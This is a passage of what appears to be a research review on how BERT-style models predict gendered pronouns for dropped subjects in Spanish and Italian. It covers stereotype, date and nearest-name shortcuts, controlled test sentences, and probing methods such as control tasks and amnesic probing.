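An Italian explaining that Maria was the frightening one would therefore tend to leave the pronoun out. The model has to put a word at the mask, and writers who use a pronoun there mostly mean the other person. A model that had learned both implicit causality and the difference between dropped and expressed pronouns could therefore show only a weak effect after "frightened" verbs. The human data for Italian make the mismatch worse, because the participants judged sentences with dropped pronouns while the models had to fill in expressed ones.

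People can still overcome the mismatch. In *Topicality, accessibility, and causality in anaphora resolution*, Vender, Nardon and Venagli (2025) gave 41 Italian speakers sentences in which the causal relation pointed to the subject or the object. The participants consistently chose the person who made sense, whether the pronoun was dropped or expressed. But their eye movements showed extra effort when the pronoun's form did not fit, especially when an expressed pronoun had to refer to the subject. A similar mismatch could affect a model's probabilities even if the model still favored the person who made sense.

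The same problem can produce a wrong label in a gender probe. In "María conoció a José en Sevilla. Estudió medicina." (María met José in Seville. She or he studied medicine.), the second sentence has no stated subject, and a reader will probably think of María. If a researcher inserts a mask there and the model ranks "él" first, it may be correctly predicting that a writer who used a pronoun would mean José, but the program will count the answer as an error.

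In Spanish the risk is probably smaller. *What corpus data reveal about the Position of Antecedent Strategy* summarises experiments in which Spanish speakers linked a dropped pronoun to the subject in 69% to 87% of cases, but an expressed pronoun to the object only about half the time. BETO's object share of about 90% is much higher, so the meaning of Spanish pronouns cannot fully explain it. The model may favour the nearer noun, as English BERT does.

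*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers 15 languages, still uses inserted pronouns in Italian. It tests pronoun gender with sentences that begin "Maria rise perché" (Maria laughed because), followed by "lui" (he) or "lei" (she). Comparing the two pronouns with each other avoids the problem of their low combined probability. But an Italian speaker who meant Maria would normally use neither pronoun, and "lei" could suggest another woman.

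### Measuring the dropped subject directly

A test can avoid these difficulties by leaving the sentence as an Italian would write it. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Do language models make human-like predictions about the coreferents*, used sentences such as "Quando Maria ha chiamato Mario, era contenta" (when Maria called Mario, she was happy). The second clause has no pronoun, so only the adjective's ending shows who was happy. The feminine "contenta" refers to Maria, while the masculine "contento" would refer to Mario.

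The sentences came from earlier experiments that timed Italians as they read each clause on a screen. People read the second clause faster when its dropped subject referred to the subject of the first clause. Michaelov and Bergen calculated the surprisal of the second clause by adding up the surprisals of its words. A model matches the human pattern if "era contenta" is less surprising than "era contento" when Maria made the call.

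They tested 12 models on five reading-time effects. Three were versions of this preference for the subject, two marked by gender and one by the person of the verb. The fourth was that readers more easily link the dropped subject to the object of the first clause if that object is a pronoun rather than a name. The fifth was that the preference for the subject was weaker when the dropped subject meant "I" or "you".

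| Model | Human effects reproduced, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| XGLM (three sizes, multilingual, left-to-right) | 5 each |
| GePpeTto (Italian, left-to-right) | 4 |
| Italian BERT (two versions) | 3 each |
| XLM-R Large (multilingual, masked) | 3 |
| XLM-R Base (multilingual, masked) | 2 |
| Italian GPT-2 (retrained from English, left-to-right) | 1 |
| UmBERTo (Italian, masked) | 0 |
| Multilingual BERT and XLM-100 (masked) | 0 each |

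The Italian BERT models thus have some human-like expectations about an omitted subject. The evidence is weaker for the preference most relevant here, because the smaller version reproduced only one of the three subject effects and the larger version reproduced two.

Michaelov and Bergen suggest that left-to-right models did better because they are more sensitive to word order, and the subject always came first in these sentences. The XGLM models are also larger and had more training data, which could explain their scores instead. That explanation does not apply to GePpeTto, which learned from 13 gigabytes of text and still did better than the larger Italian BERT, which learned from 80 gigabytes.

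A zero in the table does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. UmBERTo failed all five tests here, but a different version of it showed small effects of implicit causality in the experiments by Davis and van Schijndel. The sentences also test which of two people a reader expects, so neither ending is wrong. A researcher could test gender alone by using a text that mentions only María and checking whether "estaba cansada" (she was tired) is less surprising than "estaba cansado". A general preference for masculine endings would also affect this comparison, so the test would need the same text about José.

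### Knowing when to leave a word out

If a low probability for "ella" can reflect good Spanish, it would help to know how well models have learned when speakers drop a word. Ishizuki, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) studied this in Japanese in *To Drop or Not to Drop?* They took 2,373 subjects and objects from a collection of books, restored the ones that the writers had omitted, and showed every sentence to five native speakers with the word in place. Without knowing whether the writer had omitted the word, the speakers decided whether to keep or drop it, and whether the context required that choice or they only preferred it.

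The speakers largely agreed with one another, and their combined decisions matched the original text in 97% of cases. They dropped about half of the subjects. They agreed less on omissions that were a matter of preference. When one speaker's answers were scored against another's, the F1 was 36% for optional omissions and 75% for necessary ones.

Ishizuki and colleagues then fine-tuned Japanese BERT models on 1,459 of these decisions and tested larger models, including GPT-4, on the same questions without training them. For optional omissions, the larger BERT reached an F1 of 30% and GPT-4 reached 12%. Averaged over all four kinds of decision, GPT-4 scored 25%, compared with 27% for always keeping objects and guessing for subjects, and 59% for people.

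One question was whether a reader could still identify the person or thing if the word were missing. Gender probing depends on a similar ability, since a reader who cannot identify the dropped subject cannot know its gender. The fine-tuned BERT models came close to the human score of 86% on this question, while GPT-4 scored 53%, not far above the 48% from guessing.

The comparison is uneven because BERT learned from human answers and GPT-4 did not. It also doesn't show how much BERT had learned about omission before tuning. Ishizuki and colleagues cite earlier work that found that asking a model questions tends to underestimate its knowledge of language, compared with measuring the probabilities it gives to sentences.

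Knowing where a pronoun is missing seems to help a model understand it. Li and colleagues told seven models to watch for dropped pronouns while translating from Chinese, and the models that were better at locating the pronouns also translated them better, with a correlation of 0.96. However, seven models is a small sample, and general ability could explain both skills.

A researcher could compare the probabilities BERT assigns to "Estudió medicina" and "Ella estudió medicina" after the sentence about María. If the version without the pronoun is more probable, the low rank of "ella" at the mask is consistent with good Spanish, which would omit the pronoun here. The comparison needs care because adding any word usually lowers a sentence's probability. Ishizuki and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model could assign a higher probability to text that leaves out anything new to the reader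 simply because new information is hard to predict.

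## Does the right pronoun mean that BERT has worked out who is meant?

The rank BERT gives "ella" (she) can understate or overstate what the model has learned. A high rank can overstate it in "María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió medicina.", because a model can rank "ella" above "él" (he) without connecting the verb to María.

BERT may prefer "ella" before "estudió" regardless of the rest of the text. Most models favour the masculine, so a fixed preference more often gives the right answer for José, but some contexts favour the feminine. If María had studied "enfermería" (nursing), the stereotype that nurses are women could lead the model to choose "ella". The model could also match the gender of the nearest name, which here is the only name. The topic could also make "ella" more likely if the training text mentions women unusually often in connection with a certain place, period or activity.

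Each of these shortcuts gives the same answer as tracking who the sentence is about.

### Jobs and the commoner pronoun

Parra (2024), in *UnMASKed*, tested six masked language models on 700 English prompts such as "MASK is an engineer", divided among seven fields of work. For each prompt, Parra added up the probabilities of "he", "him" and "his" and compared the total with that of "she", "her" and "hers". The table gives an effect size that is 1 if the masculine totals are consistently higher, 0 if the feminine ones are, and 0.5 if neither is:

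| Field | BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Sports | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Service management | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Health and well-being | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Art and design | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fashion | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Parra expected stereotypes to favour women in fashion, art and service management. BERT favoured women only in fashion, so in the other two fields a general preference for "he" probably outweighed any stereotype. Parra concludes that the multilingual models are less biased, because they came closer to 0.5 in 14 of 21 comparisons. But multilingual BERT favoured the masculine in all seven fields, and in a test of dropped subjects that preference alone could lead it to the right pronoun for many of the men.

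Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, measured how large such preferences are. They combined 51 sentence frames with 60 jobs, as in "MASK dreams of being a good engineer". Their score, MALoR, averages the logarithm of the ratio between "he" and "she" over the N frames, drops the sign, and then averages over the M jobs:

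MALoR = (1/M) Σ | (1/N) Σ log₂(p(he) / p(she)) |

The smaller BERT scored 1.27, so one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other (2 to the power 1.27). Because the formula drops the sign, a model that favours "he" by this factor for every job gets the same score as one that favours "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses. In the results for individual jobs, BERT did follow the stereotypes, with "he" ahead for engineers and scientists and "she" ahead for nurses and librarians.

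They then kept the pronoun and masked the job, as in "She dreams of being a good MASK". "Nurse" and "librarian" were more probable after "she", and "engineer" and "scientist" after "he". If the model had learned which words tend to occur together, one would expect the association to work in both directions.

Hossain and colleagues also trained BERT further on news sentences, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. The score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.06. A model like this could help test dropped subjects. If it still chose "ella" for a María who studied nursing, the job stereotype would be an unlikely explanation. However, they checked the retrained models only on classifying film reviews, so the training may have affected how well the models match pronouns to people.

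### Dates and places

McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, studied cues with no obvious connection to gender. The argument starts from a causal diagram with five parts: the input text X, the pronoun Y, the person's gender G, something neutral such as a date W, and the selection S of texts for the training data. If the text reveals the gender, the main path is:

G → X → Y

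If it does not, no arrow leads from the text to the pronoun. The two can still be linked by a longer path:

X ← W → S ← G → Y

The date of a text and the gender of the person it describes both affect whether the text enters the training data, and the date also affects its wording. Suppose there were as many women as men in both 1850 and 1990, but an encyclopedia covers 2 women and 10 men from 1850 and 20 women and 30 men from 1990. Women then make up 17% of its entries from 1850 and 40% from 1990. A model trained on the encyclopedia can use the date to predict the pronoun, although date and gender are unrelated in the population.

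McMilin first simulated this with random numbers, keeping about 5% of the cases. The selection strongly affected the correlation between text and pronoun when the text contained no information about gender, but hardly affected it when the text did.

To test real models, McMilin wrote 60 gender-neutral texts by combining ten verb forms, such as "was" and "will become", with six stages of life, such as "a child" and "a teenager". Adding each of 30 dates between 1801 and 2001 and each of 20 countries to the start of every text gave 3,000 sentences like "In 1953, MASK was a teenager." The countries were the top ten and bottom ten in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality.

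In BERT and RoBERTa, feminine pronouns generally became more likely relative to masculine ones as the date became later or the country ranked higher. Model size made little difference, even over a thousandfold range. The results fit the selection explanation, but McMilin did not examine the training texts, and other writing habits could contribute. For instance, older texts often use "he" for people in general.

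McMilin then used the effect to detect sentences that leave the gender open. The method runs a sentence twice, with an early and a late year in front, and flags it if the probabilities of the gendered pronouns differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. These are the differences for four of the test sentences:

| Sentence | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor told the man that MASK would be on vacation next week. | 1.7 | 1.8 |
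| The doctor told the woman that MASK would be on vacation next week. | 4.3 | 27.3 |
| The doctor told the man that MASK would be at risk without the vaccination. | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The doctor told the woman that MASK would be at risk without the vaccination. | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The doctor is going on vacation, and the text doesn't give the doctor's gender. The person at risk is the man or the woman. A model that only copied the gender of the nearest person should be equally insensitive to the date in all four sentences, but BERT was insensitive only in the vaccination sentences. This suggests that it distinguished the doctor from the person at risk.

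The full results are weaker. On 480 sentences about 60 jobs, 77% of the sentences that leave the gender open were correctly flagged with the smaller BERT, but so were 40% of those that settle it, incorrectly. With the larger BERT, the figures were 73% and 24%. In simpler sentences such as "The female engineer said that MASK would need more time to complete the project", 68% were wrongly flagged with the smaller BERT. The threshold for flagging is low, so the correct pronoun may still have ranked first in many of these sentences, but the date had some influence even when the text stated the gender.

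### The nearer name

When a sentence mentions two people of different genders, the pronoun a model predicts can show which one it favours. *John praised Mary because he?* used 305 verbs in sentences like "John praised Mary because MASK was a dax", where the invented noun "dax" gives no clue about who is meant. For each verb, the researchers made 200 versions with different names and both orders of the genders.

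BERT's top fill was "he" or "she" in 99.0% of cases, and people who continued similar sentences began with one of these words 94.2% of the time. But BERT's pronoun matched the sentence's object for almost every verb, while people favoured the subject for about half of the verbs.

Distance explains part of this. In "Because MASK was a dax, John praised Mary", the subject is nearer to the mask, and BERT's predictions became more balanced. But they still strongly favoured the object, so BERT was not simply matching the pronoun to the nearest name.

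The verbs did affect BERT's probabilities. After the researchers subtracted its general preferences for a gender and a position, its remaining preferences had a correlation of 0.65 with people's. BERT had learned something about the verbs, but this rarely changed which pronoun it ranked first. When the sentence stated a real cause, as in "John praised Mary because MASK had done well", all the models chose the right person clearly more often than chance.

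### Controls for one sentence

A researcher can separate these explanations by changing one part of a text at a time. The table starts from a María who studies nursing, so that every shortcut gives "ella", and shows what each method would predict after each change:

| Change | Text | Tracking | Always "ella" | Job stereotype | Nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió enfermería. | ella | ella | ella | ella |
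| Swap the antecedent's gender | José nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió enfermería. | él | ella | ella | él |
| Remove the antecedent | MASK estudió enfermería. | open | ella | ella | open |
| Use a counter-stereotypical job | María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió ingeniería. | ella | ella | él | ella |
| Add a person of the other gender | María quería cuidar ancianos y José quería construir puentes. MASK estudió enfermería. | ella | ella | ella | él |

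("Ingeniería" is engineering. The last text begins "María wanted to care for old people and José wanted to build bridges.")

If "ella" still ranks first after José replaces María, the name did not decide the answer. The cause could be the job, a fixed preference for "ella", or the place, since "Sevilla" is still in the sentence. Changing the place, or adding a year of birth and varying it, would test whether such details affect the ranking.

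When the text has no antecedent, there is no correct pronoun. BERT's preference for "ella" there is a baseline for measuring the effect of a name. It is not evidence that BERT fails to track antecedents, because a model can favour one pronoun when it has no information and still use a name when there is one.

Only the text with two people separates tracking from copying the nearest name, but the job stereotype also gives "ella" there. Four versions of that text solve this problem:

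| First sentence | MASK estudió enfermería. | MASK estudió ingeniería. |
|---|---|---|
| María quería cuidar ancianos y José quería construir puentes. | ella | él |
| José quería cuidar ancianos y María quería construir puentes. | él | ella |

A model that relied only on a fixed preference, the job stereotype, the nearest name or the first name would get exactly two of the four right. Adding these cues together cannot get all four right either. Let a be the model's general preference for "ella", b the effect of naming María first (−b if José comes first), and c the effect of nursing (−c for engineering). The model chooses "ella" if the sum is positive. The two texts about a woman require a + b + c > 0 and a − b − c > 0, which add up to a > 0. The two texts about a man require a + b − c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which add up to a < 0. These contradict each other, so a model that gets all four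 right must be combining the name with what the text says about that person.

BERT might get the pronoun right just by linking "cuidar" (to care for) with nursing and taking the name next to nursing. Gautam and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their English test, where a model could connect "janitor" with "mop" without following the story. Other versions should therefore put more words between the name and the activity. The researcher also needs many names and jobs, since a model could get four texts right by luck.

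The feminine share gives more detail than the labels. Suppose that in the texts about one person, the share is 0.90 for María and nursing, 0.60 for María and engineering, 0.40 for José and nursing, and 0.10 for José and engineering. All four labels are correct. The odds of "ella" against "él" are 9, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.11, so changing José to María multiplies them by 13.5, and changing engineering to nursing multiplies them by 6. This model uses both the name and the stereotype, but the name has the larger effect.

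### What happens when a second person appears

Gautam and colleagues applied two of these controls to 37 versions of language models in English. Without an introductory sentence about the person, all the models tended to prefer "he", "him" and "his". With one, they mostly reused its pronoun. Adding a sentence about someone with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. The two people who took the same test were each right 99.8% of the time.

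Models of BERT's type did worst with one such sentence and partly recovered as more followed. Their errors also changed. With two or more extra sentences, the larger BERT's most common mistake was returning to the pronoun it had chosen without any context, not repeating the other person's. Even the correct answers do not prove that the models tracked who was meant, because the first pronoun in the text was always the right one.

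In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) repeated the experiment in German, where nouns and articles also mark gender. In "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass MASK an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that she does not work at weekends), both "die" and the ending "-in" show that the vet is a woman. Given only sentences like this, four BERT-type models almost always chose the matching masculine or feminine pronoun.

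Accuracy fell sharply when sentences about a second person came first, although the vet's gender was still marked in the same sentence as the mask. With two such sentences, between 86% and 95% of the errors in these four models repeated the other person's pronoun. The models had four pronouns to choose from, so random errors would have repeated it about a third of the time. Spanish sentences with a dropped subject offer less help than the German ones, because the sentence with the mask need not contain a noun for the person.

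Jobs had a weaker effect in German. Some occupations shifted the models towards one gender even when the article and noun marked the other, but not always towards the stereotypical one. In one grammatical case, hairdressers shifted the models towards the masculine pronoun and brokers towards the feminine. Within each model, the pattern for one grammatical case did not significantly predict the pattern for another. Mewes and colleagues attribute the weaker stereotyping to German's repeated gender marking.

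### Statistical cues are also part of knowing a language

Someone could object that these controls count ordinary knowledge of language against BERT. People also use statistical cues, including the implicit causality of verbs, and BERT's training rewards using them. If texts that mention 1821 are mostly about men, a model that favors "he" in "In 1821, MASK was a child" will predict the masked word better than one that gives both pronouns equal probability. McMilin calls the link between dates and gender spurious because women and men exist in equal numbers at all times, but the link may accurately describe what people have written.

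The objection is convincing for texts that leave the gender open, but much less so for texts that settle it. *John praised Mary because he?* notes that people whom a verb's implicit causality misleads at first still end up choosing the person who fits. The important question is therefore whether a model follows the text when a cue conflicts with it. A model could favour "ella" for nurses and still get all four versions of the text about María and José right. It would then have both the statistical knowledge and some ability to track people, whereas a model that got only the stereotypical versions right would have shown only the statistical knowledge.

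### Asking for the antecedent itself

Even a perfect score on pronouns can't show which of two women a model has identified as the referent. If Ana replaces José in the text about nursing and bridges, "ella" is correct for either woman. With untuned BERT, a researcher could compare the probabilities of "María" and "Ana" at the mask, if the vocabulary contains both names. Another approach is to train a model to identify the antecedent.

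Konno, Kiyono and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo Zero Pronoun Resolution Improves Zero Anaphora Resolution*, did this for Japanese. Their model chooses from the words in the text instead of from the vocabulary. It computes a score for each token t from that token's vector h(t) and the vector of the mask:

s(t) = (W₁h(t) + b₁) · (W₂h(mask) + b₂)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that the model learns in training. The highest-scoring token is the answer. For María's degree, the answer would be "María", which doesn't require predicting a gender.

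Training such a model normally requires texts in which annotators have marked the antecedents. Konno and colleagues first produced 17.3 million practice examples automatically from Japanese Wikipedia. They found noun phrases repeated within four sentences, masked one in the last sentence, and trained the model to find the others. In their English example, a university surveys teachers and finds that "most teachers" use the train, and the model has to connect the second "teachers" with the first. They used a single mask however long the phrase was, so that the model could not use the number of masks as a clue. The method assumes that repeated phrases refer to the same thing, which is not always true.

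They then trained the model on annotated newspaper text. To ask about a missing subject, they added a short query to the end of the text, made up of a mask, a label for the subject role and the verb. The model could also answer that the missing person was the writer, the reader or people in general, or that nothing was missing. In a Spanish test with such options, the model would not have to assign a gender to impersonal verbs.

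The F1 was 72.7% when the antecedent was in the same sentence and 48.4% when it was in an earlier one. A comparison model, which had the same amount of extra training on ordinary masked words and used a standard classifier, scored 71.8% and 45.0%. These figures cover missing objects as well as subjects, and antecedents that are things as well as people. They are not comparable with gender scores, because the gender task has only two possible answers. Like the 92% that Webster and Pitler's classifier reached, they reflect training on the task. A model that selects antecedents can still use shortcuts, such as choosing the most recent person, so it needs the same kinds of controls.

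The new training made no difference when the antecedent was more than two sentences away, and the model found only about 40% of those antecedents. Konno and colleagues noticed that in many of these texts the person appeared in the intervening sentences only as the missing subject or object of other verbs. Spanish biographies can have the same structure, where one sentence names María and the next several begin with a verb.

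## Do BERT's internal representations agree with its fills?

BERT can rank "él" (he) above "ella" (she) in a text about María even when its internal vectors contain enough information to identify her as a woman. A classifier trained on those vectors may recover her gender, but this would show only that the gender can be decoded from them. Whether BERT uses that information to choose a fill, and whether the fill is correct, each require separate evidence.

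Suppose a model's feminine share is 0.40 in every text about a woman and 0.10 in every text about a man. "Él" ranks higher in all of them, so labels based on the ranking are wrong for every woman. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.25 on the feminine share would still get every text right. The gender is decodable, and it makes the feminine share four times as high in texts about women, but that isn't enough to change which pronoun ranks higher.

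Gender can also be decodable without affecting the choice of pronoun. In its last step, BERT computes the score of each vocabulary item w from the processed vector v at the mask, a stored vector e(w) for the item, and a constant c(w):

s(w) = v · e(w) + c(w)

The difference between the two pronouns' scores is therefore:

s(ella) − s(él) = v · [e(ella) − e(él)] + c(ella) − c(él)

Only the part of v along e(ella) − e(él) can affect which pronoun ranks higher. A classifier that can use all 768 numbers in v may find the gender in some other direction, which does not affect the ranking at this step. A correct fill also requires no information about the person, because a model that always ranks "ella" higher fills María's sentence correctly.

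The right-hand side of the formula is a linear classifier with e(ella) − e(él) as its weights. A classifier trained on v could reproduce BERT's choice between the pronouns, so some agreement between the two is built in. If the trained classifier predicts gender better than BERT's choice does, either v contains gender information that the comparison of "ella" with "él" does not use, or BERT is biased towards one pronoun. A classifier trained on vectors at other words, such as a name or a job title, need not agree with the fill.

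### Gender in a Dutch BERT

Klein and colleagues studied vectors of this other kind in Dutch. They trained a BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved copies of it during training. From each copy they took the final vectors of roughly 10,000 occurrences of gendered words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother), and trained a linear classifier to separate the masculine words from the feminine ones. The classifier computes w · x + b for a vector x and labels x male if the result is positive. The weights w define a direction in the vector space, which the researchers treat as the model's gender direction.

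Accuracy started at about 50%, which is chance, and passed 68% by the end of the second epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training text). From about epoch 20 it stayed just above 92%. A classifier that used only one of the 768 numbers, number 211, reached 77%, but one that used the other 767 still reached more than 92%. The model therefore has no single "gender unit" that an experimenter could delete to erase gender.

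Klein and colleagues also report that many individual numbers can be used to identify masculine words well, while fewer can be used to identify feminine ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model treats male as the default. But part of the pattern could come from the classifiers. The sample has slightly more masculine words than feminine ones (5,170 against 4,798), so a classifier given an uninformative number will tend to answer "masculine" every time, which would identify all the masculine words and none of the feminine ones.

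The main test used 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber). For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the vector of the job title fell on the masculine or the feminine side of the gender direction, and counted it as correct if the side matched the person's gender. A sentence was stereotypical if most Dutch workers in the job had the same gender as the person. Many Dutch job titles have both a neutral form and a feminine form with a suffix, such as "verpleger" and "verpleegster" (nurse). Sentences about men used only the neutral form.

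| Sentences | Accuracy, stereotypical | Accuracy, counter-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| About men | 93% | 40% |
| About women | 78% | 46% |
| About women, neutral title | 60% | 9% |
| About women, feminine title | 97% | 83% |

The feminine suffix accounts for most of the success with women. When the sentences with neutral titles are grouped by job, changing "the man" to "the woman" made almost no difference to which side the title fell on. In jobs that mostly women do, the neutral title fell on the feminine side in 60% of the sentences about women and 60% of those about men. In jobs that mostly men do, it did so in 9% of the sentences about women and 7% of those about men.

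It may still have moved the vectors. Counting only which side of the boundary a title falls on has the same weakness as counting only the rank of a pronoun, since a title can move a long way towards the feminine side without crossing the boundary. The position of the boundary is also uncertain, because the formula for scoring the job titles leaves out the constant b that the classifier learned. Some of the stereotypes are also weak. "Kunstenaar" (artist) counts as a male job although 41% of artists in the statistics are women.

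It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Devlin and colleagues trained the original BERT on more than a hundred times as much text. The test sentences are also much shorter than the passages in the books, so they give the model little context.

For mask-filling, it matters most which word's vector is measured. To predict a pronoun in a later sentence, BERT can use the vector of "vrouw" directly, so the vector of "loodgieter" need not contain the woman's gender. Klein and colleagues limit their conclusions to the representations and did not test the model on other tasks. A direct comparison would use a text such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter. MASK werkt in Utrecht." The ranking of "zij" (she) and "hij" (he) before "werkt" (works) would show whether the fill matches the woman's gender or the gender associated with the job.

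Even at the job title, the gender direction mixes word endings with stereotypes. Klein and colleagues suggest separating the two with invented titles such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which have different endings but no stereotypes.

### Gender in Spanish vectors

Classifiers can also decode gender from Spanish text with high accuracy. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, used short online biographies in English, French and Spanish. They averaged multilingual BERT's final vectors over all the tokens in each biography and trained linear classifiers on the averages. Accuracy was 99% in English and 86% in Spanish, compared with 54% and 73% for always answering "male". A classifier trained on English got 84% of the Spanish biographies right.

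Fewer pronouns could help explain the lower Spanish score, and so could wrong labels, because a program assigned the labels from names and pronouns. In either language, the average includes the vectors of gendered words such as "she" or "doctora" (woman doctor). High accuracy therefore shows that the average preserves the text's gender markings, but not that BERT connected them with a verb whose subject is missing.

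A classifier may also rely on words that merely tend to accompany one gender. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues tested this in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), using sentences from two Spanish treebanks. Their program changed the gender of one noun referring to a person and of every word that agrees with it, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". The rest of the sentence stayed the same, even when the result was odd, such as a man giving birth to six babies.

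Classifiers that predicted gender from whole-sentence vectors were right more than 90% of the time on the original sentences, but only about 60% once the data included the altered versions. Amini and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes overestimate how much the vectors encode gender. The balance of the data may explain some of the drop. In the training part of the larger treebank, masculine nouns outnumber feminine ones by 1,029 to 203, so always answering "masculine" would score 84%. Adding an altered copy of every sentence lowers that baseline to 50%. The altered sentences were also imperfect, as a native speaker accepted 76% of a sample of the gender changes as grammatical.

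### When the classifier learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the model's vectors. They trained a classifier to tag parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a predecessor of BERT. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so the classifier has to memorise them.

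They call the difference between the real and the control accuracy selectivity:

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers score nearly the same on the real tags. But the large network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech.

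*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike a real language task.

For gender, a control task could give each name a random label, so that "María" and "José" belong to group A and "Lucía" to group B. If a classifier learned these groups as easily as it learned gender, it might also have memorised from the labelled examples that María is a woman. Testing on new names would prevent this, since the classifier could not predict the random label of an unseen name and control accuracy would fall to 50%. Klein and colleagues took a similar precaution by never using the same word in both training and testing. This may not fully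 work, because "stiefmoeder" (stepmother) and "schoonmoeder" (mother-in-law) both contain "moeder", and the tokenizer may split them into shared pieces.

The same concern applies to the 92% that Webster and Pitler report for their Spanish classifier. Its match with the Dutch 92% is a coincidence, since one figure is an F1 and the other an accuracy. A linear classifier on BERT's vectors has 769 adjustable numbers, whereas fine-tuning normally adjusts the whole network, about 110 million numbers in multilingual BERT, and so can learn far more of the task from the labels. During fine-tuning, the Spanish classifier could have learned which names belong to women, or that a dropped subject usually continues the subject of the previous sentence.

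Fine-tuning can reveal more about what a model learned in pretraining when the new examples do not train it to give the answer being tested, as when Davis and van Schijndel alternated the gender of the pronouns they inserted. Webster and Pitler used labels that trained BERT to give the right answer, which makes sense for building a translation tool but is less informative about untuned BERT.

Further experiments could separate the two contributions. One could train a network of the same design on the same labels, starting from random weights instead of BERT's. If it also scored about 92%, pretraining would have contributed little. Another could leave BERT's weights unchanged and train only a linear classifier at the mask, with a random-label control. A third could reduce the number of labelled texts. If a few hundred were enough to bring BERT close to 92%, most of the relevant knowledge probably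 came from pretraining. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences raised selectivity, because the real task needed fewer examples than the random one.

### Removing information and rerunning the prediction

To find out whether BERT uses some information, a researcher can remove it from the vectors and let the model finish its prediction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear classifier for the property. If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, the method removes that direction from every vector h:

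h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The method then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. BERT's output layer predicts words from the final vectors.

Removing hundreds of directions could damage the predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the model the correct value of the removed property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

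They tested English BERT on six grammatical properties and types of name, but not on gender. These are four of the results for masked words:

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Commonest answer | BERT's accuracy at the mask, before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84% | 32% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 91% | 86% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
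| Start of a phrase | 86% | 59% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is decodable but barely used. The classifiers were about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, yet removing phrase-boundary information lowered BERT's accuracy by only about one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. Part of speech clearly matters, especially for pronouns. When the masked word was a pronoun, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 62%.

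The random control was essential for a fifth property, the grammatical relation between a word and the one it depends on. Removing this property cut accuracy from 57% to 5%, but removing as many random directions had the same effect, because the method had erased practically the whole vector.

For a dropped subject, the researcher would take vectors from many texts about women and men, remove the gender directions, and check whether the feminine share still differed between María and José. Doing this to the last vector at the mask would prove little. If the removed directions include e(ella) − e(él), the score difference becomes the same constant in every text, so the same pronoun always scores higher, regardless of what BERT computed earlier. Removing gender from the name's vector in an earlier layer and then running the remaining layers would be more informative.

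That version is also limited, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that classifiers could recover a property in later layers after they had removed it from an earlier one. After Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds of removal on Spanish vectors, their Spanish gender classifier scored 72.5%, about the same as always answering "male". When they removed directions learned from English instead, the classifier still scored 82.8%. A study of Spanish pronouns would therefore need directions learned from Spanish text.

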